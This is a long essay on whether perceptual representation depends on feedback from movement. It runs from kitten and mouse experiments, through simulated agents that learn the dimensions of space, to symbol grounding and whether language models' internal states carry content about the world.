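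Held explained this by reafference, the sensory change caused by an animal's own movement. In a stable room, each step changes the image in its own way, so a walking kitten can learn which change goes with which motor command. A carried kitten sees the changes without issuing any commands to walk.

Held's group reported similar results in adults wearing prisms that shifted the image sideways. People who walked around corrected their sense of direction, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who drove the wheelchair themselves did not either, which suggests that the feedback has to come from the particular movement that needs correcting. But several other laboratories found that people adapted just as well when someone else moved them, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement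 helps people adapt but is not essential.

### Bored kittens and hidden paws

A kitten that rides round the same drum for hours has little reason to look at it and may doze off. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens had paid too little attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. These kittens could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side although they had not walked in the light, while kittens that had as much light but less to interest them could not.

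The go-cart drivers controlled what they saw, so they are not a clear counterexample to Held. The kittens that watched the cars are a better counterexample, although they could also turn their heads to follow a car and see how their view changed. Walk also seems to have obtained a result more like Held's earlier, in the 1960s. Judging by the title of some unpublished notes, *At 27 days the active animals were significantly better*, kittens that moved themselves did better on a first test than passive ones.

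Another objection is that every test required the kitten to do something, so the carried kittens may have had weak legs or a general reluctance to respond. Hein and colleagues answered this in 1970 by covering one eye at a time. A kitten walked with one eye open and rode with the other open. Later it passed the tests when it used the first eye and failed when it used the second, though its legs were the same in both cases. The experiment doesn't rule out inattention, because a kitten may have been less alert whenever it was riding.

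The collar experiments give better evidence against inattention as an explanation. Hein and Held (1967) raised kittens that could walk about in the light but wore wide collars that hid their forepaws. When an experimenter lowered one of these kittens towards a surface, it stretched out its paws at the right moment. But if the surface had gaps, the kitten could not aim its paws at the solid parts, though it had no such trouble using vision to walk around. A bored or sleepy kitten should have been bad at both aiming its paws and walking around. In a later version, kittens could see their paws with only one eye, and they could aim a paw only when using that eye.

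### An eye that cannot move

The carried kittens could still move their eyes, and Hein came to think that eye movements were the first step in learning to guide movement by sight. He and Rhea Diamond had found earlier that kittens cannot learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight. Hein (1980), in *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, proposed that walking by sight depends in turn on eye movements.

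To test this, he cut the nerves to the muscles of one eye in kittens that had grown up in darkness, and sewed the other eye shut. The kittens then lived in the light and walked about freely. The paralysis was permanent in four of them, and they could not find their way through an obstacle course a month after surgery or a year later. In five others, operated on by a different method, the nerves grew back after about 13 weeks. These kittens ran the course without bumping into anything a week after their eyes first moved.

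The surgery also left the eye unable to focus on nearby objects. But when Hein used drops to blur the focus of kittens whose eyes could move, they learned to get around within a week. Kittens that had grown up in the light before the surgery still steered and reached accurately with the paralysed eye. So kittens need eye movements to acquire these abilities, but not to use them.

Hein concluded that eye movements help the kitten build a "representation of visual space". A kitten can learn that when its eye points a certain way, light on a certain part of the retina comes from a certain direction. It can then use what it has already learned when it moves its head, walks or reaches.

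The surgical results alone don't show that kittens walk and reach by sight using a common map of the space around the body, because a learned link between the eye and the legs could also survive the operation. The order in which the two abilities develop is better evidence. If they were separate skills, a kitten should be able to learn either one first. Reaching comes second, which makes more sense if both depend on a common map.

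### Mice in a virtual tunnel

Held and Hein could observe only their kittens' behavior. In 2017, Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller published a version of the experiment with mice in which they also recorded from the visual cortex. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes it in full.

The mice lived in darkness from birth, except for six two-hour sessions that began when they were 32 days old. In each session, two mice ran on separate floating balls with their heads held still, and each saw a virtual tunnel. One mouse's running moved the walls of both tunnels. Its partner could also run freely, but its running didn't affect what it saw. The two groups ran about equally, so weak legs or sleepiness is unlikely to explain any difference between them. The partners still had some normal visual feedback, because moving their eyes changed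 what they saw in the usual way.

The experimenters then let every mouse control its own tunnel. At random moments while a mouse was running, they froze the walls for one second. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when this happens, which neuroscientists call a *mismatch response*. To check that the cells were not simply reacting to the stopped image, the experimenters later replayed the same scene, including the stops, and examined the cells' activity when the mouse was standing still.

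In mice that had controlled their tunnels, 38.3 per cent of 2,259 excitatory cells responded to a mismatch, and on average the cells hardly responded to the same stop when the mouse was at rest. In the uncoupled mice, 20.2 per cent of 2,104 cells responded to a mismatch. Their average response to a mismatch was weaker, and no larger than their response to the stop at rest. Each group had nine mice.

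Attinger and colleagues explain a mismatch response as the result of a subtraction. In simplified form, running excites the cell and the moving scene inhibits it:

activity = running speed − speed of the scene,

with no firing if the result is zero or less. Suppose a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second. The walls go past at 20 as well, so the cell is silent. If the walls freeze, the result is 20 and the cell fires. If the walls freeze while the mouse is standing still, the result is 0. The recordings fit this account. In the coupled mice, cells that running excited tended to be cells that the moving scene inhibited. In the uncoupled mice this pattern was missing, and the two inputs tended, if anything, to push a cell in the same direction.

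Yet cells in the two groups responded similarly when the mouse started to run and when the scene started to move. Each input seemed normal by itself, and the uncoupled mice lacked only the right way of combining them.

Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature Selectivity Can Explain Mismatch Signals in Mouse Visual Cortex*, questioned whether these cells compare a prediction with what the mouse sees. They argued that a cell's preference for certain visual features may be enough to make it respond when the scene stops. This may well be true of some cells, but it is hard to see how it could explain the difference between the two groups of mice, which had seen the same scenes.

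After a few days in normal light, the two groups' mismatch responses had become about equal, partly because those of the coupled mice had shrunk. In separate tests, mice from both groups learned to steer down a virtual corridor over six one-hour sessions. This doesn't show that the uncoupled mice started out with normal skills, because the training gave them control over what they saw. The test was also small, with six coupled and four uncoupled mice.

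### What the cortex needs in order to learn

If experience sets the balance between the two inputs, the connections that carry them have to be adjusted. In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, Widmer, O'Toole and Keller (2022) tested whether this adjustment happens in the visual cortex. NMDA receptors are molecules that many connections need to strengthen. The researchers removed them from the visual cortex on one side of the brain in young mice that had never seen light, then gave the mice six sessions in a tunnel that followed their running. Mismatch responses were weaker on the treated side than on the other. The reduction was about as large as in mice that had never had control over what they saw. Removing the receptors from adults that had grown up normally did not affect these responses.

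The early loss also affected what mice could learn later. Widmer and colleagues trained mice for an hour a day to steer down a virtual corridor for water. After seven days, 13 mice that had lost the receptors as adults had improved, and so had six untreated mice raised in darkness. Six mice that had lost the receptors before first seeing light had not improved. They also hadn't learned, as the other mice had, to turn back when the scene suddenly swung 30 degrees to one side.

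The mice with the adult loss had no more receptors in this area during training than the mice with the early loss, so the task seems to require something the receptors help set up during the animal's first experience of seeing while moving, rather than the receptors themselves. The early loss also weakened the cells' responses to moving stripes, so what the receptors help set up might not be specific to the animal's own movement. Poor vision could account for some of the poor steering.

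In *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex*, Mahringer, Zmarz and colleagues (2022) tried to separate a mouse's first sight from its first normal experience of controlling what it sees. They recorded from mice every 12 hours for six days. The mice were first kept in complete darkness, then saw virtual scenes only during recording sessions, and finally lived in normal light. The researchers tracked three genes that become active when cells are changing their connections, in groups of seven, five and four mice. Cells that came to respond strongly to visual input tended to have high levels of one gene, *Arc*, and cells that responded strongly to running tended to have high levels of another, *egr1*. This suggests that the brain may use different mechanisms to adjust the two inputs, but it is only a correlation. The study also didn't fully separate sight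 from control, because the mice controlled the virtual scene for about eight minutes in each session.

*Learning prediction error neurons in a canonical interneuron circuit* (Hertäg and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a computer model to show that cells could learn to subtract without any access to what their inputs mean. In the model, whenever an excitatory cell's activity departs from its resting level, inhibitory connections change to bring it back. This resembles the rule by which the electric fish learns to cancel its own pulse. The simulated cells started with random connections and received a mixture of scenes that matched the animal's movement and scenes that moved while it was still. They ended up responding only when the scene moved less than expected from the animal's running.

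How fast the cortex learns seems to depend on the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline throughout the cortex. Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, recorded from its fibres in 13 mice. The fibres became active when the scene stopped while the mouse was running or started moving while the mouse stood still. Their activity increased with the size of the prediction error, regardless of its direction, and was similar in visual and motor areas. When the researchers stimulated the fibres with light while mice ran through the tunnel, cells in the visual cortex learned within minutes to respond less to the scene movement caused by running. A change of this size normally takes days during development.

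Piccinini held that learning from action needs internal signals of value. The signal from the locus coeruleus marks an outcome as unexpected rather than as good or bad, so it is not quite a signal of value. It also responds to a puff of air, and its activity rises and falls with the width of the pupils, a common measure of alertness. Walk's explanation and Held's may therefore be less opposed than they seemed. A carried kitten issues no commands to walk, so its brain has few predictions about the scene that could turn out to be wrong, and it may have learned slowly partly because little surprised it.

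### A missing representation or a missing skill

The carried kitten that steps onto the deep side of the cliff might not represent the drop at all, or it might represent the drop but be unable to use that representation to guide its feet. In the first case, feedback from movement helps give the representation its content, while in the second it helps a kitten learn to use a representation it already has.

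The order of development Hein reported supports the first reading, and the mismatch responses give it limited support. A cell that fires when the scene moves too little for the mouse's running speed carries information about a relation between the mouse and its surroundings. In mice raised without control over the scene, few cells came to carry this information selectively.

Most of the other findings favour the second reading. The uncoupled mice had normal responses to the moving scene. The collared kittens put out their paws as a surface approached and steered around obstacles, so they must have had some representation of where things were, but they could not use it to aim a paw. A kitten that passed the tests with one eye and failed with the other had a representation of space, but could not access it or could not use it through the second eye.

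Kittens also do some things by sight with hardly any practice. *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens* (2021) describes kittens that spent their first six weeks in darkness. Within a day of coming into the light, they followed a swinging ball with their heads and struck at it. Yet on another test, in which they had to see which of two doors was closed before stepping down, they seemed blind for one to five days. Their ability to see fine stripes took about three months to become normal. So whether a kitten appears to have spatial vision depends heavily on the test.

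The visual cliff is a particularly doubtful test of what an animal represents, since an animal may see a drop and not mind it. *Availability of Peripheral Optic Flow Influences Whether Infants Cross a Visual Cliff* reports a study of 62 infants aged nine and a half months. Adding visual texture made the more experienced crawlers more likely to cross the deep side to reach their parents, but it had no such effect on infants who had crawled less. The researchers think that crawling teaches infants to use the movement of the scene to sense their own motion, and that this contributes to their wariness of heights. The carried kittens may also have lacked a reason to avoid the drop, but this would not explain why they failed to stretch out their paws.

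On Piccinini's account, the two readings do not fully exclude each other, because content requires both a power to track something and a power to guide behaviour towards it. The carried kitten's visual states could have had the power to track things without the power to guide behaviour, like the cells in an infant rat's motor cortex that respond to its forelimb before they can move it. But Piccinini also claims that one learning process shapes both powers together. The uncoupled mice lacked the feedback their cells needed to combine responses to the scene with running, yet the cells still came to respond normally to the scene. In these cells, at least, the two powers seem to develop partly through different processes.

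The carried kitten's mistakes also differ from those of Sperry's frogs, which consistently struck in the wrong direction. A carried kitten chose the deep side about half the time. If it had represented the deep side as shallow and the shallow side as deep, it should have chosen the deep side nearly every time. Its choices look more like those of an animal that was not using the information, as both readings predict.

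### People who have never moved normally

There is some evidence that people who have never been able to walk or reach can represent space without trouble, which suggests that content does not depend on feedback from those movements. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002), in *Spatial Cognition in Young Children with Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, tested children whose muscles had always been too weak for them to walk. They kept track of where a toy was hidden as well as healthy children did. Like the carried kittens, such children see the world move past while someone else moves them, and they can still move their eyes. But they have had years of this experience, compared with the kittens' 30 hours, and many can use their hands.

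People born without arms are in some ways like the collared kittens. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation*, found that such people can recognise and interpret other people's hand movements as accurately as anyone else, so it is possible to represent reaching without having done it.

*Saccades Without Eye Movements* (Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay, 1997) describes a human counterpart to Hein's kittens with paralysed eyes, a student who had never been able to move her own. She looked around by moving her head in quick jumps, much as other people move their eyes, and could read and carry out everyday tasks. Hein's kittens could also move their heads, but this was not enough for them. The student's success suggests that in people one kind of movement can replace another, though it doesn't show that someone could manage with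 no movement at all.

Early movement seems to matter for some spatial abilities. Stanton, Wilson and Foreman (2002) asked physically disabled teenagers to find shortcuts in a simulated maze. Those whose mobility had been most limited in early childhood did worse than those who had become less mobile later. They may have represented the maze less accurately, or only had less practice at planning routes. Either way, their difficulty was with a more demanding task than avoiding a drop, which the carried kittens could not do reliably.

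No one has studied a person who could see from birth but had never moved their body or eyes. Studying such a person would be the clearest test of whether content requires feedback from action, though it is unclear how they could report what they saw.

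## A simulated rat that works out the dimensions of space

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* that a person who had never moved could not have formed the idea of space. He reasoned without experiments, asking what in the sensations a mind receives and the movements it makes could reveal that there is a space outside it. About a century later, researchers in Paris turned his idea into a computer simulation of a rat's head, controlled by an algorithm that has no information about which of its inputs come from the eyes or which of its outputs turn the head. A real brain starts with more than this, because genes lay out much of its wiring, but the extreme case shows how much an animal could learn just from moving and sensing.

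### Scrambled cables

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can still pull each lever, watch what changes, and work out from the pattern which levers move the vessel and which dials belong to its outside sensors.

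Nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike, but the input from each sense changes differently when the animal moves. A blink interrupts vision but not hearing. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. O'Regan and Noë call such regularities laws of *sensorimotor contingency*.

Some of these laws hold however the brain encodes its input. If you slide your gaze along a long straight line, the line keeps exciting the same receptors, because each stretch of it looks like the next. The pattern of firing in the brain therefore stays the same, and would even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve. If you move your gaze off the line, the pattern changes. So a brain could detect that a line is straight without first decoding the pattern. This is close to Buzsáki's view that firing acquires meaning through action, although O'Regan and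 Noë deny that seeing consists of having an internal representation of the world.

### Changes that the body can undo

Poincaré had looked for a law of this kind that would reveal space. Your sensations change if a red ball rolls to the left, and also if it turns blue. You can undo the first change by following the ball with your eyes, which brings its image back to the same part of the retina, but no movement will undo the change of colour. Poincaré concluded that this distinguishes a change of position from a change of state. Someone who could not move would experience both kinds of change but would have no reason to separate them.

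His definition also explains why we say that two different objects have made the same movement. The sensations from a red ball rolling a metre to the left may have nothing in common with those from a grey box sliding a metre to the left, but the same movement of the body corrects both. Only bodily movements that carry the sense organs along together, as if they were parts of one solid object, can do this. These movements form what mathematicians call a *group*, which roughly means that any two of them in succession amount to a third, and that each has a reverse.

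### Fourteen, twenty-seven and thirty-five

*Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors* (Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, 2003) describes a simulated rat with 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, one sensor in each ear and four whiskers on each side of the jaw. The simulation randomly mixed the 90 signals from these sensors into 300 inputs to the algorithm. It used a different random mixture to turn the algorithm's 300 outputs into 16 movement parameters. Six controlled the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had five more, with three for the direction of gaze, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The rat's surroundings consisted of nine small light sources.

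At any moment, the inputs are a list of 300 numbers, and a small movement changes the list slightly. The algorithm counts the *independent* changes, meaning those it cannot get by adding up multiples of the others. To do this, it ranks the directions of change by size and looks for where the size drops to almost nothing.

The algorithm first sent out random commands while the lights stayed still. It found 14 independent changes, not 16, because an eye's pupil and eyelids both alter only how much light gets in. The algorithm then held its commands constant while the lights moved, and found 27 independent changes, because each of the nine lights can move in three dimensions.

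If the two sets had nothing in common, they would together contain 14 + 27 = 41 independent changes. The algorithm found only 35. The shared part therefore has

14 + 27 − 35 = 6

dimensions. It consists of the sensory changes that either the body or the world can produce. When the head moves a centimetre to the right, the eyes, ears and whiskers receive what they would have received if everything else had moved a centimetre to the left. A head can shift along three axes and rotate about three, which makes six. Turning one eye is not part of the overlap, because it leaves the other eye, the ears and the whiskers as they were, and no movement of the lights does that. Nor is the movement of a single light, which the rat cannot imitate by moving its head.

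The subtraction is easier to check in a smaller case. Suppose a head can only slide along a line and widen its pupil, and its surroundings are two lights that can slide along the same line. The body and the world can each produce two independent changes. But sliding the head to the right has the same effect as sliding both lights to the left, so with enough sensors the algorithm would find only three independent changes in total. The number of shared changes is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which corresponds to the one dimension of the line.

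The algorithm also identified which commands produce the shared changes. The earlier random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids in uncoordinated ways, but these moved the head as a rigid whole, each with an arbitrary mixture of shifting and rotating.

Six is the number of independent rigid movements, from which the number of dimensions has to be worked out. A space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2 such movements, which gives three on a plane, six in ordinary space and ten in four dimensions. Six therefore implies three dimensions only if the movements include rotations. A six-dimensional world in which things could shift but not rotate would also give six. An algorithm could tell these worlds apart by changing the order of its movements, since two shifts have the same result in either order and two rotations about different axes usually do not. Philipona and colleagues had started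 to test this but did not include it in the simulation.

### Why the scrambling does not matter

The count of six depends only on which events have the same sensory effect. If moving the head and moving the lights produce the same 90 signals, they also produce the same 300 inputs, however the simulation mixes the signals. Events that produce different signals also produce different inputs, as long as the mixing loses no information. Philipona and colleagues compare this to measuring the light from a single lamp with a meter whose scale is unknown. We learn nothing from one reading, but the readings are equal at all points the same distance from the lamp, and they remain equal if we change the scale.

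Someone programmed this algorithm without matching it to the meanings of its inputs. The mixing was random, so no input belonged to an eye or an ear in particular. Swapping the meanings of D and C in the program about dogs and cats led to false conclusions, but swapping any two of the rat's inputs before it starts to learn does not change the result. A swap after learning would cause errors, as Sperry's rotation of the frog's eye did, but the algorithm could correct them by repeating the procedure. Like the learning rule in the electric fish, the algorithm needs access only to vehicles.

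### From a count to a map

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* that an agent could count the dimensions of space and still have no notion of space. They tried to get closer to that notion with a simulated arm that moves a simple eye on a plane. The arm has four joints, but three numbers specify the eye's position and orientation. Many joint settings therefore give the eye the same position and orientation, and in any given scene these settings all produce the same input. By grouping them, the simulation produced a map of the eye's possible positions and orientations.

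Such a map would also include changes that are not spatial, such as an adjustment to the eye's sensitivity. In *Discovering space* (2018), the same researchers therefore used Poincaré's test. After an object moved, the arm took up a posture that restored the earlier input, if such a posture existed. Sometimes the object's lights changed their arrangement instead, and no posture could undo that. The 648 successful postures formed a map in which neighbouring positions of the eye lay next to each other. But the map was curled into a tube, because it measured distance by how far the joints had to turn.

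The simulation improved the map by having the arm undo the same movement of the object from many starting postures. These corrections all cover the same distance in space, so the simulation adjusted the map to make their lengths equal. After ten rounds the two-dimensional map was flat. When the researchers used it to plan the shortest path between two positions, the eye moved in a straight line, whereas paths planned with the earlier map had been curved. To save computing time, they found the postures by using the arm's own equations and the true movement of the object. A real learner would have neither, so the simulation shows that the information is available but doesn't show that an animal could find it.

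Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, let their simulated agent search for matches. In the simplest version, a muscle slides a single light sensor along inside the body. Suppose the sensor reads 7, 3, 9, 4 and 6 at muscle settings 1 to 5. The scene then shifts by one step, and the sensor reads 7, 3, 9 and 4 at settings 2 to 5. The agent records which settings gave the same reading before and after the shift, pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. The same shift would produce the same pairs in a different scene, even though the readings would differ.

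The list of pairs therefore stands for a movement, whatever moves. In a two-dimensional version, the agent used such lists to recognise the same movement in a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. It could also tell whether a circle had changed shape or only seemed to because the agent had moved.

An animal may not need to look for matches as such. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) trained simulated agents only to predict what they would sense next. When the agents explored in certain ways, their internal coding of motor commands came to reflect the layout of the positions their sensors could reach.

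### Telling the body's changes from the world's

The experimenters arranged the simulated rat's two learning phases, but an animal would have to separate them for itself. It should be able to tell when its own commands are constant, because its brain can use copies of them, as the electric fish's brain does. Poincaré relied on a similar difference between changes we make voluntarily, which come with sensations from the muscles, and changes that simply happen to us.

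It is harder for the animal to tell that the world is staying still while it moves. It could move, return to its starting posture, and compare its input with what it was before. If the input is the same, probably nothing else has changed. Philipona and colleagues' algorithm does not include this test. *Discovering space* requires only that the agent move more often than its surroundings change, which is true of most animals most of the time.

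A more serious difficulty is that an animal's surroundings seldom move as a whole. All nine of the simulated rat's lights moved, but the walls of a room do not. An animal sitting still in a room would therefore never receive the sensory changes that its own walking produces, and the overlap would have fewer than six dimensions. The animal also could not undo the movement of another animal crossing the room, because following it with its eyes would shift the image of the walls. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that an agent could look for matches in a small part of its visual field, or could treat its own walking as a movement of the world and undo it with the rest of its body.

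Being carried might help as well. When a cat carries a kitten, the whole room moves relative to the kitten's head, although the kitten has issued no command to walk. Held and Hein's kittens were carried for many hours but could not walk to undo the changes in what they saw. Terekhov and O'Regan cite that experiment as evidence that animals need action to acquire spatial notions. The experiment is weak evidence for Poincaré's claim about motionless beings, because the kittens could still move their heads and eyes.

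### Whether the rat represents space

In an earlier article, *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal describe a similar result as the dimension of what the organism "will call physical space". But the simulated rat does nothing with the number six. The researchers recognised it as the number of rigid movements because they already knew some geometry. The algorithm found commands that move the head rigidly, but it did not use them to navigate. On Piccinini's definition, a structural representation has the function of guiding behaviour towards its target. The rat's signals contain evidence about space, as a tree's rings contain evidence about its age, but nothing in the simulation has that function.

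The reaching arm is a better candidate. Its map mirrors the layout of the positions the eye can take up and determines which path the eye follows. The map can also be wrong. It lacked one position within the arm's reach because the search for a posture had failed there. But the map covers only where the eye can go, not where other things are. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest extending it with another of Poincaré's ideas, that to locate an object is to represent the movements needed to reach it. They also doubt that an agent needs an explicit map, and think its knowledge of space consists of its ability to predict the results of its movements.

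Even a map that guides behaviour need not be about space. Terekhov and O'Regan describe an imaginary listener that cannot move and hears only notes and chords. It has one vibrating hair cell, which it can tune by changing the cell's stiffness. When a chord rises by some interval, the listener can retune the cell by the same interval and restore its original response. It can therefore build the same kind of list of pairs as the agent with the light sensor, and by Poincaré's test a change of pitch would count as a change of position.

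Terekhov and O'Regan call this a false notion of space, and suggest that physical space may be only a construct of our perceptual systems. It seems better to say that the listener correctly represents pitch, because its states track pitch and it uses them to deal with changes in pitch. On this reading, the example gives no reason to doubt that space exists, but it does show that the pattern of matches alone cannot determine what an internal map is about. That must also depend on what the map is connected to or what it is for.

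The simulated rat could have similarly mistaken brightness for a dimension of space. Its lights moved but never dimmed. If they had all dimmed together, the rat could have produced the same change by narrowing both pupils, and the algorithm would presumably have counted seven shared dimensions. Laflaquière and colleagues accept that an agent might treat brightness as an extra dimension of space, and point out that this would still be useful. An observer would call it a mistake, but it wouldn't make any of the agent's predictions fail.

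A brain might separate brightness from the other six dimensions by testing whether the order of events matters. Dimming the lights and moving the head give the same result in either order, whereas a shift and a rotation usually do not. Even then, nothing in the brain's signals would show that those six dimensions were the spatial ones.

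## Symbol grounding: Searle, Harnad and language models

The algorithm that controlled the simulated rat found six shared dimensions, but nothing in its signals showed that they were dimensions of space. Philosophers have raised a similar problem about computers that process language. A program can manipulate the word "hamburger" even though only the people who read the word connect it to hamburgers. Giving the computer a body might solve this problem. Language models can help test whether a body is necessary, because many have learned from text alone.

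### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle discussed programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, but it arrives burnt to a crisp and he storms out without paying. If someone asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers took this to show that the program understood the story.

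Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. The rulebook tells Searle which characters to pass back, and identifies them only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker. Yet he doesn't understand them, or even know that they are answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

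The processing in the room fits the meanings of the characters because the people who wrote the rulebook knew Chinese. This fit is as easy to explain as it was in the program about dogs and cats. But the room has no connection of its own between the characters and hamburgers.

The *robot reply* proposes putting the computer inside a robot to give its symbols causal links to the things around it. A camera would let the robot see, and the program would move its arms and legs. Searle answered that this concedes his point that understanding takes more than running a program. He also denied that the links would help. If the room were inside the robot's head, some of the characters that reached Searle would come from the camera, and some that he passed back would make the motors move, but he would still see only characters and have no idea that he was moving an arm.

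The first answer is fair, but the second proves less than it seems to. It shows that one component of the robot doesn't know what the symbols are about, and the same is true of the components of an animal. The connections in the electric fish's brain change according to the timing of impulses, whatever caused them, yet the fish finds worms. If the robot has states about hamburgers, they belong to the whole robot. Searle answered a similar objection about the original room by saying that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. That answer doesn't work for the robot, because he could not memorise its camera and arms.

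### A dictionary with no way out

Searle's argument is about understanding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how the symbols inside a system could mean anything independently of the people who interpret them.

Harnad thought that a computer that has only symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, so the person would never learn what any word was about. Someone who already spoke a language might eventually decipher the dictionary, as scholars have done with some ancient scripts.

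Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. An *iconic representation* is a transformed copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sense organs. A system can compare two such copies to tell that two animals look different, but it can't identify either animal this way, because one horse casts countless patterns. A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from other things. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, and that the category's name would then be a grounded symbol. The system could combine grounded symbols to ground others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

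Most words don't need a direct connection to the senses. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn all the others in a dictionary from their definitions. But those first words cannot also be learned from definitions. If "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big", a learner has to learn one of them some other way.

### Grounded symbols and wrong rules

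Grounding concerns how a symbol connects to things, while coordination concerns how a system comes to process the symbol in a way that fits that connection. A system can have either without the other.

Suppose we attach a camera and a microphone to the program about dogs and cats. One network has learned to recognise dogs and puts D in memory when it detects one, and another does the same with C for cats. Two more networks ground B in the sound of barking and M in the sound of meowing. All four letters now have the kind of grounding Harnad described in 1990. But if the first line of code adds M when D is in memory, the machine will detect a dog and infer that a meowing animal is there. The code is wrong even though the networks classify their inputs correctly. The Chinese Room has the opposite fault, since its rules suit the meanings of its symbols but it has no way to connect those symbols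 to anything.

Harnad expected grounding to help with processing, because a grounded system would handle its symbols partly according to the sensory features behind them. Grounding does help with some inferences. A system that builds "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes" can work out that zebras have stripes. But the features that identify a dog don't determine whether to chase it or flee. The right response depends on what kind of animal is responding and what it needs, and a cat that recognised dogs perfectly could still be wired to stalk them.

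The two problems are harder to separate if a state's use helps to determine its content. Piccinini thinks content includes a power to guide behaviour, so a state that tracked dogs but made the cat treat them as mice would not be straightforwardly about dogs. In 2023 Harnad described grounding as the capacity to recognise things in the world and manipulate them, which also includes some coordination, but his iconic and categorical representations explain only the recognition.

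### The vector grounding problem

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it receives part of a passage and estimates the probability of each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the network's connections. The network handles each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts come to have similar vectors.

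Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could not learn what words mean. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams recounts their example of a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. After listening long enough to two people exchanging messages in English, the octopus cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. Its replies about coconuts are sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the word to one.

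The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that language models can escape this predicament. They circulated a first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023 and published the final one in February 2026. They begin by distinguishing five things that people call grounding:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "Paris" to the city.
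- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to representations of kicking.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- *Communicative* grounding is what speakers do to make sure they are using words in the same way.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects words to a store of information, such as a medical database.

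Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding explains how representations connect to the world, because the other four kinds connect representations to further representations. They raise the same objection to Harnad's remedy, which connects words to sensory representations. Harnad could reply that a horse causes its icon with no other representation in between. He agrees that the problem is about referents, but insists that the system itself must be able to recognise and handle them.

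Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function.

They think language models meet the first condition through people. People perceive and act on the world and write about it, so the patterns in their writing reflect patterns in the world. This connects the models to the world indirectly, as many of our own thoughts are connected to it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others who had more direct contact.

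The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text rewards a network for predicting the next token, which seems to give its states functions that concern only language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply appeals to a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more probable. If the judges always prefer the more accurate answer, internal states that help the model produce accurate answers will survive this training. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer. Jumbly Grindrod objects that such a minor stage of training could hardly make the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this stage doesn't have to explain why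 models are impressive, since simple animals have states with content too. They say it matters because of the standard of success it introduces.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Suppose a body of text states the capitals of 50 countries, each in the same 200 wordings. A network could memorise all 10,000 sentences, but it could store much less by learning the 50 facts and the 200 wordings separately. Training may therefore favour states that track the facts behind the text.

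Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the activity to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Othello is unusually tidy, and that a model trained on ordinary text may do something similar only in limited domains.

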